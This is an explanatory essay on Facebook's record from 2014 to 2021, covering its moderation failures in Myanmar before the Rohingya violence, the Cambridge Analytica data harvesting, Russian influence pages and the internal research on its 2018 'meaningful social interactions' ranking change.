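In May 2014 Facebook told the activists that it had one reviewer who could read Burmese. It had two by February 2015 and four at the general election that November, when it had 7.5 million users in Myanmar. Although the number of Burmese-reading reviewers had quadrupled, the number of users per reviewer had risen from about 1.2 million to nearly 1.9 million.

Facebook's community standards, its rules about what people may post, were not available in Burmese until September 2015. Users had a Burmese reporting tool a little earlier, but the compassion team had developed its approach, asking the poster to reconsider, for quarrels between people who knew each other. That is sensible when a teenager wants a classmate to take down an embarrassing photograph, but it does nothing about a nationalist monk who wants the post to spread. There were also too few reviewers to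 read the reports sent through the tool. In June 2017 the manager in Yangon said that Facebook reviewed reports within six hours on average, but the activists' own data later showed a median of about 48 hours, counting only the reports that were reviewed.

In practice Facebook relied on the activists to find dangerous posts and send them in by email, WhatsApp or Skype. Staff usually dealt with the copy they received and left the duplicates up. The activists sent most of their urgent messages in the evening, Myanmar time, when staff at the Australian office responsible for the country were asleep.

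Facebook's software was little help in moderating Burmese posts. The company had no Burmese classifiers, programs that pick out likely violations for a person to check. In 2017 it tried removing posts that contained "kalar", a slur for Muslims, but the same syllables occur in the ordinary Burmese words for chair and chickpea. Much of the country also typed in a font that didn't follow the international standard for encoding text. Reuters reported in August 2018 that Facebook's translation feature had turned a Burmese call to kill every "kalar" in Myanmar into an English sentence about rainbows.

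Some of these problems were hard, but Facebook could easily have hired more reviewers sooner. By November 2018, after a year of very bad publicity, it had 99 Burmese speakers reviewing posts, or about one for every 200,000 users. It could have paid for that many in 2015, when it made a profit of $3.7 billion. In August 2018 it also banned 20 people and organisations, including the military's commander-in-chief.

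### What the UN, BSR and Amnesty found

The UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in March 2017. The government refused to let its members in, so the mission interviewed 875 victims and witnesses, mostly outside the country, and checked their accounts against satellite images, documents and video. It reported in September 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate and that the company's response had been "slow and ineffective".

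Someone had posted on Facebook that a human rights defender was a "national traitor" for supposedly helping the mission, and commenters called for him to be killed. The mission reported the post four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. Facebook removed it weeks later, after the mission went through a personal contact at the company. Months after that, the mission found at least 16 copies still circulating.

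Interviews with survivors are good evidence of what soldiers did in a village, but much weaker evidence of how Facebook posts affected the people who read them. The mission's chair had told reporters in March 2018 that social media played a "determining role", but the mission did not make so strong a claim in its written report. It called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence, and regretted that Facebook could not supply figures on hate speech for Myanmar alone.

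Facebook commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility). For BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), consultants visited Myanmar twice between May and September 2018, spoke to around 60 people there, whom they did not name for safety reasons, and interviewed Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR warned that its conclusions were only as good as the information it received, and that the assessment did not cover how well Facebook carried out its policies. It advised Facebook to bring in people who understood the country, study how hate speech spreads there, and prepare for the 2020 election.

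BSR's central finding was that Facebook was "directly linked" to harm when people broke its rules to incite violence, but had not caused or contributed to human rights violations "via its own actions". Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which BSR applied, a company that causes or contributes to a harm should help to put it right. A company that is only directly linked to the harm should use its influence to reduce it, but doesn't owe the victims a remedy.

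Amnesty International's 2022 report *The Social Atrocity* put Facebook in the more serious category. PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022) recounts that the company had for years presented itself as a neutral platform that malicious people misused and that failed to moderate them adequately. Under that description, the harm was misuse. Amnesty argued that Facebook's design also caused harm, because its ranking and recommendation systems favoured posts that drew strong reactions, and the company itself chose what to promote.

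Amnesty concluded that Facebook "knew or should have known" that its systems were spreading hatred of the Rohingya. It based this on the warnings from Myanmar and on internal research, going back to 2012, on how the company's algorithms could lead to serious harm. A much-quoted line from 2016, that "our recommendation systems grow the problem", came from research on extremist groups in Germany. It shows that people at Facebook understood the mechanism, and they knew from the warnings where the danger was greatest. Together, the research and the warnings made it foreseeable that Facebook would contribute to the violence, but they don't show how large the contribution was. Amnesty also reported that Rohingya youth groups had asked Facebook for $1 million for education in the refugee camps, and that the company refused because it did not "directly engage in philanthropic activities".

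Facebook has admitted part of this. It had already conceded that it was slow to respond when it published BSR's assessment in November 2018. Alex Warofka, one of its product policy managers, wrote then that "we can and should do more", but he also cited BSR's statement that Facebook alone could not bring about the changes Myanmar needed. The activists themselves say that staff sometimes declined to act on a post from Myanmar because Facebook's rules applied worldwide and the same decision elsewhere might restrict legitimate speech.

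### Whether the violence would have happened anyway

Hatred of the Rohingya is much older than Facebook. Military operations drove out some 200,000 of them in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, and a citizenship law of 1982 left most of the rest stateless. When violence broke out in Rakhine in 2012, only about 1% of the country was online. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar committed genocide in 2017. The evidence was that its forces killed about 10,000 Rohingya, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) notes that the court named both decades of discrimination and hate speech as contributing causes. The army had already driven out the Rohingya twice without Facebook,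 so it could presumably have done the same in 2017.

*The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) describes a network of 43 Facebook pages that the military ran or had links to. Thirty-six of them published over 10,000 pieces of hate speech between July and December 2017. The International Court of Justice treated this campaign as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent and found that, together with discriminatory laws, it "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence". But the judges rejected, by fourteen votes to one, the claim that the posts amounted to direct and public incitement to genocide.

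Madden's comparison with Rwanda suggests a way to measure how much difference an atmosphere makes. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive the main hate radio station with villages where hills blocked the signal. In a 2014 paper, he attributed about 10% of participation in the genocide to the broadcasts. If Facebook's effect in Myanmar was similar, most of the violence would have happened without it, but the violence it caused would still be a very large harm. The figure may not apply to Myanmar, because soldiers acting on orders did much of the killing in Rakhine and needed less persuading than villagers. A proper estimate would require the local data that Facebook could not give the UN.

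The counterargument is much weaker for the riots. In Mandalay, a specific false rumour spread on Facebook and a crowd formed within days. Old prejudice made people ready to believe it, but without the rumour there might well have been no riot that week.

If the expulsion of 2017 would have happened regardless of what Facebook did, the company caused less of the harm and perhaps owes less for it. That wouldn't excuse its decisions in 2014 and 2015, because nobody at the company could have known then that its choices would make no difference.

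### How much of it Facebook foresaw

The answer differs for the riots, the mass violence and the military's secret campaign.

Riots set off by online rumours were foreseeable by 2013, and Facebook's own policy staff foresaw them after July 2014 at the latest. On the available evidence, the company discounted the risk. Sixteen months after a senior executive travelled to Myanmar because of a fatal riot, Facebook had four people reading Burmese.

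Mass violence against the Rohingya was also foreseen, since outsiders told Facebook in 2013 and again in 2015 that it was possible. Staff could reasonably have thought it unlikely. But hiring more reviewers and acting against organised groups, the same remedy as for the riots, was cheap enough to justify even if the violence was unlikely. Facebook gave this danger too little weight as well, though that judgement is less certain than the one about the riots.

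The military's network of pages is the hardest harm to classify as foreseeable or unforeseeable. Hunt (2026) reports in *International Court* that the judges heard about hate campaigns run through fake accounts. In 2011, Evgeny Morozov had described governments posing as ordinary users, and the activists had warned of organised actors, but the recorded warnings up to 2015 concern monks and nationalists more than covert officers. The network was foreseeable in outline, but the public record doesn't show that anyone at Facebook foresaw it before 2017.

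The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the activists published their account five years after the violence, and they have good reason to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. However, the meetings have dates and named participants, and Madden received an emailed reply to the warning. Second, no public document shows who decided how many Burmese reviewers to hire, or what figures they had. It is hard to believe that a busy executive lost track of Myanmar among the warnings from other countries, because, according to the activists, Facebook's compassion team was studying the case and its executives had heard about it as a prime example. The company as a whole discounted the danger, but showing that a particular executive did so before September 2017 would require records that have not become public.

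### Rohingya claims against Meta in 2026

The International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to pay compensation and will set the amount later. The court has no jurisdiction over Meta, as Facebook's parent company has been called since 2021.

Rohingya refugees sued Meta in the United States in late 2021 for at least $150 billion, according to the Lemkin Institute's *US Court Dismisses Rohingya Hate Speech Lawsuit Against Meta*. A district court dismissed the case because the refugees had missed a two-year deadline. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on a different ground, Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* quotes the court's reasoning that "matching users with content is publishing conduct",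 even when the users have not asked for the content. Amnesty, by contrast, regards this matching as Meta's own action.

The plaintiffs had also complained that Facebook offered no way to report posts in their own language, one of its best-documented failures in Myanmar. They mentioned this complaint once in their opening brief and did not defend it against Section 230 in their reply, so the judges held that they had forfeited the argument.

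All three judges thought their court's earlier decisions had read Section 230 too broadly, and urged a larger panel to reconsider them. The plaintiffs asked for that rehearing in May, and Meta opposed it in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). In November 2026 the court was still following those decisions. Another Ninth Circuit panel applied them in *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) to block a claim that Instagram's algorithms had connected a trafficking victim with the people who exploited her.

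## 2010 to 2018: App data, election interference and Facebook's new mission

Facebook's own software made it easy for app developers to mishandle users' data, a risk the company warned investors about in 2012. In 2010 it launched the Graph API, a set of tools that let outside developers draw data from its servers. EFF, a digital rights group, calls the first version "extremely powerful" and permissive, because developers could get data about the people who used their apps and about those people's friends.

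Someone who wanted to play a game or take a quiz saw a box listing the information the app wanted, and clicked to agree. If the list included "friend permissions", the same click released data about the user's friends, who saw no box and might never have heard of the app. Sandy Parakilas, who policed developers' use of data at Facebook in 2011 and 2012, explained this to the British Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in March (*Oral evidence*, 2018). Friends could block the transfer by changing a setting, but only if they knew it existed. Once the data had left, Facebook could not see what the developer did with it. Its rules forbade selling the data or giving it to data brokers (firms that compile and sell personal information), but it had few ways to catch anyone who broke them.

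The design let apps include a user's friends. A farming game, for example, needed a player's list of friends to show her their farms. Access to data also attracted developers, and their apps brought more people to Facebook.

### From one quiz to 87 million profiles

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, created a Facebook app for his studies in November 2013. In June 2014 he agreed to collect data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that wanted to aim advertisements at American voters according to their personalities. A complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), describes how they did it.

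1. A survey company paid Americans a few dollars each to answer questions, and asked them to let Kogan's app collect their Facebook data.
2. Half of them refused at first. The organisers then added a promise that the app would not download their names or "any other identifiable information". It collected their Facebook user IDs anyway, and each ID leads to one person's profile.
3. The app also took the names, birthdates, home cities and page "likes" of their friends.
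4. Kogan worked out which likes went with which answers, and used the pattern to give personality scores to friends who had answered no questions.
5. He matched the scores to voter records and sent the results to Cambridge Analytica.

In December 2019 the FTC ruled unanimously that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users, according to LexBlog's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019).

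About 270,000 people installed the app. Parakilas multiplied that by 200, his rough figure for an average user's friends, to get 54 million, close to the 50 million that newspapers first reported. On 4 April 2018 Facebook raised the number to as many as 87 million (Segarra, 2018, *Facebook Says Millions More Users Were Affected by the Cambridge Analytica Scandal*). That is about 322 people per installer. The installers' friend lists must have been longer than that on average, because many people would have been on more than one list and Facebook counted each account once.

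The higher number, 87 million, is an upper limit. TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook* quotes Facebook's explanation that it had used "as expansive a methodology as possible" and did not know exactly how many people the app had affected. The FTC put the number of app users' friends affected at 50 to 65 million. Cambridge Analytica received data on fewer people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, alleged in its complaint, SEC (2019), that Kogan transferred data on about 30 million Americans.

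In April 2014, Facebook announced a new version of the Graph API that would not give apps data about users' friends, but it let existing apps keep that access for another year. Kogan's app was one of these, which, according to the FTC, made him an appealing partner, and he collected most of the data that summer. When Zuckerberg announced the change, he said people were sometimes surprised to find that a friend had shared their data. Parakilas, who had left Facebook by then, suspected commercial motives as well. Facebook took 30% of payments inside apps on its website but nothing from apps on phones, so the apps were becoming less valuable to it while the risk stayed the same.

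### What Facebook's staff knew, and when

| Date | Who knew | What they knew | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Facebook, from the FTC | Choosing "Friends Only" did not keep data from apps that friends used | Public complaint |
| 2011 to 2012 | Senior executives, from Parakilas | Data brokers and foreign states might get data through apps | His recollection |
| October 2012 | Zuckerberg and Sam Lessin, a product executive | Developers might leak data | Emails |
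| September 2015 | Staff who handled political advertising | Cambridge Analytica might be copying data from public profiles | Internal messages |
| December 2015 | Policy, legal and other staff | Kogan had given Cambridge Analytica personality scores | Both parties confirmed it |
| June 2016 | Staff who settled the matter with Kogan | He had also sold it underlying user data | His signed certification |

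Parakilas said he made a slide presentation mapping the system's weak points and listing possible bad actors, and showed it to executives in charge of apps and privacy. He told Frontline (*Facebook Insider Says Warnings About Data Safety Went Unheeded By Executives*, 2018) that the people he had warned included some of Facebook's five most senior executives. Facebook's spokesman gave no direct answer to that claim. When Parakilas asked for more audits of developers, he said, "essentially, they did not want to do that". He could not remember one physical audit of a developer's stored data in his 16 months there. His impression was that Facebook thought investigating and finding abuse would put it in a worse legal position.

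He no longer has the slides, so the account rests on his own memory, and it favors him. But it predates the headlines of March 2018. He gave Frontline its interview the month before, and Axios' *The Facebook whistleblower wave* quotes an earlier opinion piece in which he wrote that Facebook put collecting data ahead of protecting users. The FTC's 2011 complaint also confirms that the weakness he described existed and that the company knew of it. Facebook had settled that complaint by agreeing to get users' consent before sharing their data. One of its vice presidents later told the British committee that the company regarded its privacy controls as consent, and acknowledged that others would disagree.

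Six4Three, a developer that had lost access to data about users' friends, obtained the 2012 emails from Facebook in a Californian lawsuit. The British committee made Six4Three's founder hand them over while he was visiting London, and published 250 pages in December 2018. Tech Monitor quotes Lessin as saying it "troubled me greatly" that users didn't see exactly what they were giving to apps. Zuckerberg told Lessin he doubted that leaks were as great a strategic risk as Lessin thought. He said he couldn't think of a case where data had passed from one developer to another "and caused a real issue for us", and asked for examples.

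Zuckerberg's request for examples was reasonable, but Facebook rarely audited developers, so it was unlikely to have any. He was also asking about trouble for Facebook rather than for its users. If a user's birthday and home town ended up with a data broker, the user might never find out, and Facebook would have had no issue to record.

Much of the rest of the published correspondence is about money. Executives discussed charging developers about ten cents per user per year to read data. In September 2013 an employee wrote that certain apps would have to spend $250,000 a year on Facebook advertising to keep their access. Zuckerberg wrote in November 2012 that an app that helped people share might be "good for the world" but was not good for Facebook unless people also shared back to Facebook. Nine months earlier, he had told investors that Facebook made money in order to build better services.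 Facebook responded that the emails were only part of the story and were misleading without context. The emails do come from a selection made by an opponent of Facebook. In the same November email, Zuckerberg also favoured letting apps see for free which of a user's friends also used them.

The messages of September 2015 are weaker evidence than some headlines implied. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Raised Cambridge Analytica Concerns Early, Records Say* (2019) reports that staff in Facebook's political advertising group called Cambridge Analytica "sketchy (to say the least)" and asked for an investigation. They suspected scraping, the use of software to copy what anyone can see on public profiles. Grewal (2019), a Facebook lawyer, responded in *Document Holds the Potential for Confusion* that the rumour came from a competitor of Cambridge Analytica, that an engineer found no evidence for it,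 and that nobody at Facebook knew about Kogan's sale until December. Grewal was right that the suspected scraping and Kogan's sale were separate matters. However, Britain's Information Commissioner told Parliament that three senior managers had exchanged emails about the Kogan breach earlier in 2015. The two accounts are compatible if she meant the scraping messages, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether she did.

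In December 2015 *The Guardian* reported the harvesting of Facebook users' data. Facebook now knew about the misuse and no longer had to foresee it, which makes its later conduct harder to defend. It demanded that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica delete the data and accepted their assurances. More than 30 employees learned of the violation, according to the SEC, and during the 2016 campaign some members of the advertising team could see that Cambridge Analytica was naming its audiences after personality traits. Facebook didn't tell the affected users until 2018. Its annual report in January 2016 still described misuse of data as something that could happen, and in 2017 the company told reporters that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing.

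Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them, and $5 billion over an alleged breach of its 2011 agreement with the FTC, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that nine of the company's statements about its response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal were wilfully deceptive, according to Hendrix's *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (2026).

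Facebook's 2012 filing shows that it had foreseen this kind of misuse, but the company discounted the risk. Executives who could have ordered audits knew about a regulator's complaint and still relied on rules they barely enforced.

### Russian pages and advertisements

Kogan broke Facebook's rules by selling data he had obtained through its tools. Russian operators mostly used the pages, groups and advertisements that Facebook offered everyone, but under false names. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, employed people to pose as Americans online. Colin Stretch, Facebook's general counsel, told Congress in late 2017 that the agency had run about 120 pages, which published some 80,000 posts between 2015 and 2017. About 29 million Americans received these posts directly, and as many as 126 million may have received them in total, including through other users' shares,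 likes and follows.

The agency also spent about $100,000 on some 3,000 advertisements, which around 10 million Americans saw, more than half of them after the election. Most of the advertisements dealt with race, immigration, guns and religion and did not mention a candidate. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the agency targeted African Americans more than any other group. In May 2016 the agency used one of its pages, Heart of Texas, to announce a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and another, United Muslims of America, to announce a rally at the same place and time. Promoting the two events cost it about $200. People turned up to both and shouted at each other across the street.

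In a separate operation, Russian military intelligence officers stole emails from Democratic organisations and officials and publicised them through outlets including a Facebook page called DCLeaks.

Stretch testified that before the election, Facebook's security staff had detected accounts linked to Russian military intelligence targeting employees of the main political parties, and had reported this to the American authorities. The staff also removed accounts tied to DCLeaks. They did not detect the Internet Research Agency's activity until 2017.

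Two days after the election, Zuckerberg answered a question about fake news in general, not about Russia, by saying it was "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had influenced the result. In December 2016 Alex Stamos, the chief security officer, briefed him and other executives on what his team had found about Russian activity. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, was angry that the team had investigated without approval. In April 2017 Stamos and two colleagues published a paper on "information operations". They did not name Russia but wrote that their data did not contradict the US government's conclusion about who was responsible. In July a spokesman told CNN that Facebook had seen no evidence of Russians buying advertisements in connection with the election, but seven weeks later Stamos announced that the company had found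 such purchases.

On 27 September, Zuckerberg wrote that calling the idea crazy "was dismissive and I regret it". In April 2018 he told Congress that Facebook had not done enough to prevent people from using its tools for harm, including foreign interference in elections. He said that being slow to identify the Russian operation was one of his greatest regrets.

The kind of work the agency did was foreseeable. In June 2015 Adrian Chen had described it in *The New York Times Magazine*, including a hoax about a chemical explosion in Louisiana that the agency's staff had spread to frighten Americans. A careful person at Facebook who read the article could have searched for the agency's accounts and payments. No public document shows that anyone at Facebook expected the agency to buy advertisements aimed at American voters, so this harm was less clearly foreseen than the misuse of app data. The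 evidence that Facebook discounted the risk is also weaker. The December briefing covered findings made after the vote, and the staff who spotted military hackers before the vote had acted on what they found.

### Whether it changed votes

Exposure figures sound large because they count everyone who might have scrolled past a post. Stretch estimated that the agency's posts made up about one in 23,000 of the items in Americans' feeds.

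Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) had better data, though from Twitter. They surveyed almost 1,500 Americans during the 2016 campaign and matched each person's answers to the posts in that person's feed. One per cent of the users received 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and the most exposed were strong Republicans, who had probably chosen their candidate already. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow (2017) studied fake news from all sources, most of it not Russian. They calculated that one fake article would have needed the persuasive power of 36 television advertisements to change the election result.

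These studies can't rule out a small effect, and Donald Trump won the three deciding states by a total of about 78,000 votes, or roughly 0.6% of those cast there. They also leave out the stolen emails. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argues in *Cyberwar* (2018) that the emails probably influenced the result by changing what journalists covered and what the debate moderators asked. Her argument is plausible, but most of this influence would have come through the press, and Facebook would have played a minor part.

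The evidence that Cambridge Analytica changed votes is weaker still. Kogan said that his scores were more likely to get all of a person's traits wrong than all of them right. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the firm's staff had doubted their methods. Andrew Bosworth, the Facebook vice president, later called the affair a "non event" in another leaked memo, according to ITPro's *Facebook exec calls Cambridge Analytica scandal a "non event"*. He thought Facebook had helped to elect Trump, but credited the campaign's skill with ordinary advertising. He is probably right about the votes. But tens of millions of people were harmed regardless of who won, because they lost control of personal information without knowing it.

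### "The Ugly" as an argument

Bosworth wrote his earlier memo, "The Ugly", on 18 June 2016, in the middle of that campaign. His argument, from the full text that The Next Web published, runs roughly as follows:

1. Connecting people can do good, and it can also get people killed.
2. Facebook believes in connecting people so deeply that anything that connects more of them, more often, is in effect good.
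3. Therefore everything Facebook does to grow is justified.

The first premise is true, and Bosworth was franker about it than Facebook was in public. He attributed both outcomes to users, saying connection is good "if they make it positive" and bad "if they make it negative". But this undermines his second premise, because Facebook can't know that more connection is good without finding out what people do with it.

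Bosworth supported the second premise only by citing the depth of the company's belief. He added that this was perhaps the one area where the metrics "tell the true story", which is true only if connection is valuable regardless of its consequences.

A respectable argument close to Bosworth's compares Facebook to a motorway. Engineers know that people will die on the road, and most people accept this because it is useful to millions. Facebook's benefits might justify the deaths linked to it in the same way, but that claim requires an estimate of both. Road engineers also reduce the danger by installing crash barriers. Bosworth gave no estimates and did not mention any safeguards.

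Even if connecting people did more good than harm overall, it wouldn't follow that all of Facebook's growth work was justified. Bosworth's list of justified work included "questionable contact importing practices", which means collecting people's address books, and "subtle language that helps people stay searchable by friends". Each tactic has its own harms, which may outweigh its benefits. Bosworth also wrote that the best products don't win and "the ones everyone use win". That explains why growth was good for Facebook, but it seems at odds with his assurance that the company wasn't doing it for itself.

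After the leak, Bosworth said that he had meant to provoke, and that the debate "helped shape our tools for the better", according to VentureBeat's *Facebook VP's memo suggests relentless growth is good* (2018). A former employee recalled the memo as one of his least popular posts, which supports his account. Even if he meant to provoke, at least one colleague had seen the growth team much as he described it 16 months before the memo. In one of the emails that the British Parliament published, from February 2015, a Facebook manager discussed a plan to upload Android users' call and text records, partly to improve friend suggestions. The manager called the plan "pretty high-risk" for public relations and expected the growth team to "charge ahead and do it". Facebook later said that users had to opt in.

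Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had disagreed strongly with the memo, and that "we've never believed the ends justify the means". He added that Facebook had changed its whole mission the year before because connecting people was not enough. That change suggests that at least some people at the company had previously treated connection as enough.

The leak may also have made later decisions harder to trace. Raicu cites reports that employees began deleting old comments that might look bad in a newspaper.

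### The 2017 letter and the new mission

Zuckerberg set out the new thinking in February 2017 in "Building Global Community", a letter of almost 6,000 words. He still thought Facebook should bring people together, and now wanted it to build communities that were supportive, safe, informed, civically engaged and inclusive. The letter is much more candid than the one he wrote to investors in 2012. He acknowledged hoaxes, bullying and suicides on live video. He also admitted that the design of social media can cause harm, writing that it rewards simple messages and, at its worst, pushes people towards extremes.

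He also named some bad actors, hoping that artificial intelligence would help Facebook find and remove people who were recruiting for terrorist groups. He did not mention Russia, although Stamos had briefed him two months earlier and American intelligence agencies had published their findings in January.

In June 2017, at a meeting of Facebook group organisers in Chicago, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company's new mission was "to give people the power to build community and bring the world closer together". He told them he used to think giving people a voice and helping them connect would make the world better "by itself". He now thought Facebook had to do more, because society was still divided. He was withdrawing the central assumption of his 2012 letter, that sharing would lead to better understanding.

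Like the old wording, the new wording doesn't mention bad actors. Harmful groups can still fit it, since a violent movement is a community and its members are close. The tools Facebook announced that day did address abuse, and one let a group's organiser remove a troublemaker and all his posts in a single step. That tool helps honest organisers, but it was no use against Heart of Texas, where the organiser was the bad actor.

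Zuckerberg planned to get a billion people into "meaningful" groups, and he said software for recommending groups had already helped 50% more people join them. He said this a year after Facebook researched German extremist groups.

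## 2018 to 2021: What platforms' own research found about ranking and teenagers

In January 2018, seven months after adopting its mission of bringing the world closer together, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in the News Feed, the personalised list where people spent most of their time on the site. The new ranking favoured "meaningful social interactions", which staff shortened to MSI. Mosseri (2018), the head of the feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* and promised more posts from friends and family, more that would start a conversation, and fewer from publishers and businesses.

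In a post that WGBH (2018) quoted, Zuckerberg wrote that using social media to connect with people is linked to long-term happiness and health, while passively watching videos or reading articles may not be. He expected the new changes to the feed to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Earlier changes had already cut that time by roughly 5%, according to Fortune (2018).

Facebook also had a commercial reason, which it publicised less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using the site. The two motives are compatible, and Zuckerberg told investors that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent watching.

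Most of what outsiders know about the results of this research comes from Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. She chose which documents to copy. She gave them to Congress, the SEC and *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them that September. The documents about ranking and teenagers mainly concern harms caused by the platform's design rather than by misuse.

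### How the ranking scored a post

Facebook put the first version together in little more than a month. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which responses they found meaningful, and ran experiments to see which responses led people to post more, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

| Response to a post | Points |
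|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz, up to 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare, generally of five or more different words | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

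Suppose a woman posts a photograph of her new baby. Her friends give it 60 likes (60 points), eight "love" reactions (40) and three proper comments (90), for a total of 190 points if friends count in full. A political page posts an insult about a minister, and strangers give it 20 likes (20 points), 40 "angry" reactions (200) and 30 comments (900), most of them abusive. That makes 1,120 points, or 336 after the discount for strangers. The insult drew only slightly more responses than the photograph (90 against 71), but it scores far higher because so many of them were comments, which earn 30 points each whether they are kind or abusive.

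This sum shows what the formula rewarded, but it can't reproduce anyone's feed, because the real feed ranked posts by how software predicted each user would respond, along with thousands of other signals. A reshare with a few words attached earned as much as a thoughtful comment, although Facebook's survey had found that many people put little value on having their posts reshared.

### What happened to political posts

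In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook that its new ranking rewarded publishers' most divisive work. A BuzzFeed list about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while the site's articles about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic, but a Facebook researcher who looked into it that November found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when their comments were more negative. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and websites. The researcher wrote that the financial incentives did "not appear to be aligned with our mission".

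In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that party staff in several countries had also complained about the ranking change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and gave the ranking change as the reason. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and some may have blamed the algorithm for attacks they wanted to make anyway. But the accounts fit the click data, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints.

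Users got part of the promised benefit. Posts from close friends were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. The number of comments fell more slowly, and more people used Facebook each day. But in repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's data scientists thought the harm from the weight on reshares and comments outweighed the benefits of the rest of the change.

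Facebook's decisions about the "angry" reaction are the most clearly documented. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, found that Facebook had counted every reaction emoji as five likes since 2017. A staff member had warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and abuse. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Colleagues proposed giving the angry reaction less weight, but the plan was cancelled at the last minute. Facebook cut the weight to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

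The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that "love" carried the same weight as "angry" and that people used it 25 to 30 times as often. The objection is right about the average post. Angry reactions, at five points each, supplied less than 2% of all the points from likes, loves and angry reactions in the weekly totals in a 2020 document. But they clustered on the worst posts, where they could make a large difference. Although Facebook couldn't have been sure in 2019 that removing them would have no downside, it could have tested the change on a few million users.

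Facebook's ranking gave extra weight to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, well beyond people who knew the original poster. In spring 2020 Facebook removed this boost for civic and health topics, after tests showed this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed going further. In a memo to colleagues that April, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

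No comparable record has come out about Myanmar. In this case, a named executive heard the evidence, and a colleague wrote down his reason within weeks. The record is her summary rather than his own words, but on this evidence he discounted the harm, since he made the fix conditional on a measure his own staff had found to be part of the problem. A Facebook spokesman told the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, though nobody in the documents had said it was. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

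### Extremist groups and "Sparing Sharing"

In research on Germany in 2016, Facebook staff concluded that the company's recommendations made extremism worse. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, reported that Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. According to the research, Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the people who joined extremist groups.

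The 64% figure doesn't show by itself that the software favoured extremist groups, because recommendations may have produced the same share of people joining gardening groups. Either way, Facebook was advertising extremist groups that it could have excluded, and a year later it was planning to use such recommendations to help get a billion people into groups.

In 2017 and 2018 Facebook had a task force on polarisation called Common Ground, alongside new "integrity teams" for false news and spam. A slide from 2018 contained a warning that Facebook's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". Common Ground suggested showing people a wider range of groups, and letting moderators move an argument about vaccines from a parenting group to a temporary group. It admitted that some of its ideas were "antigrowth". Facebook later disbanded the task force.

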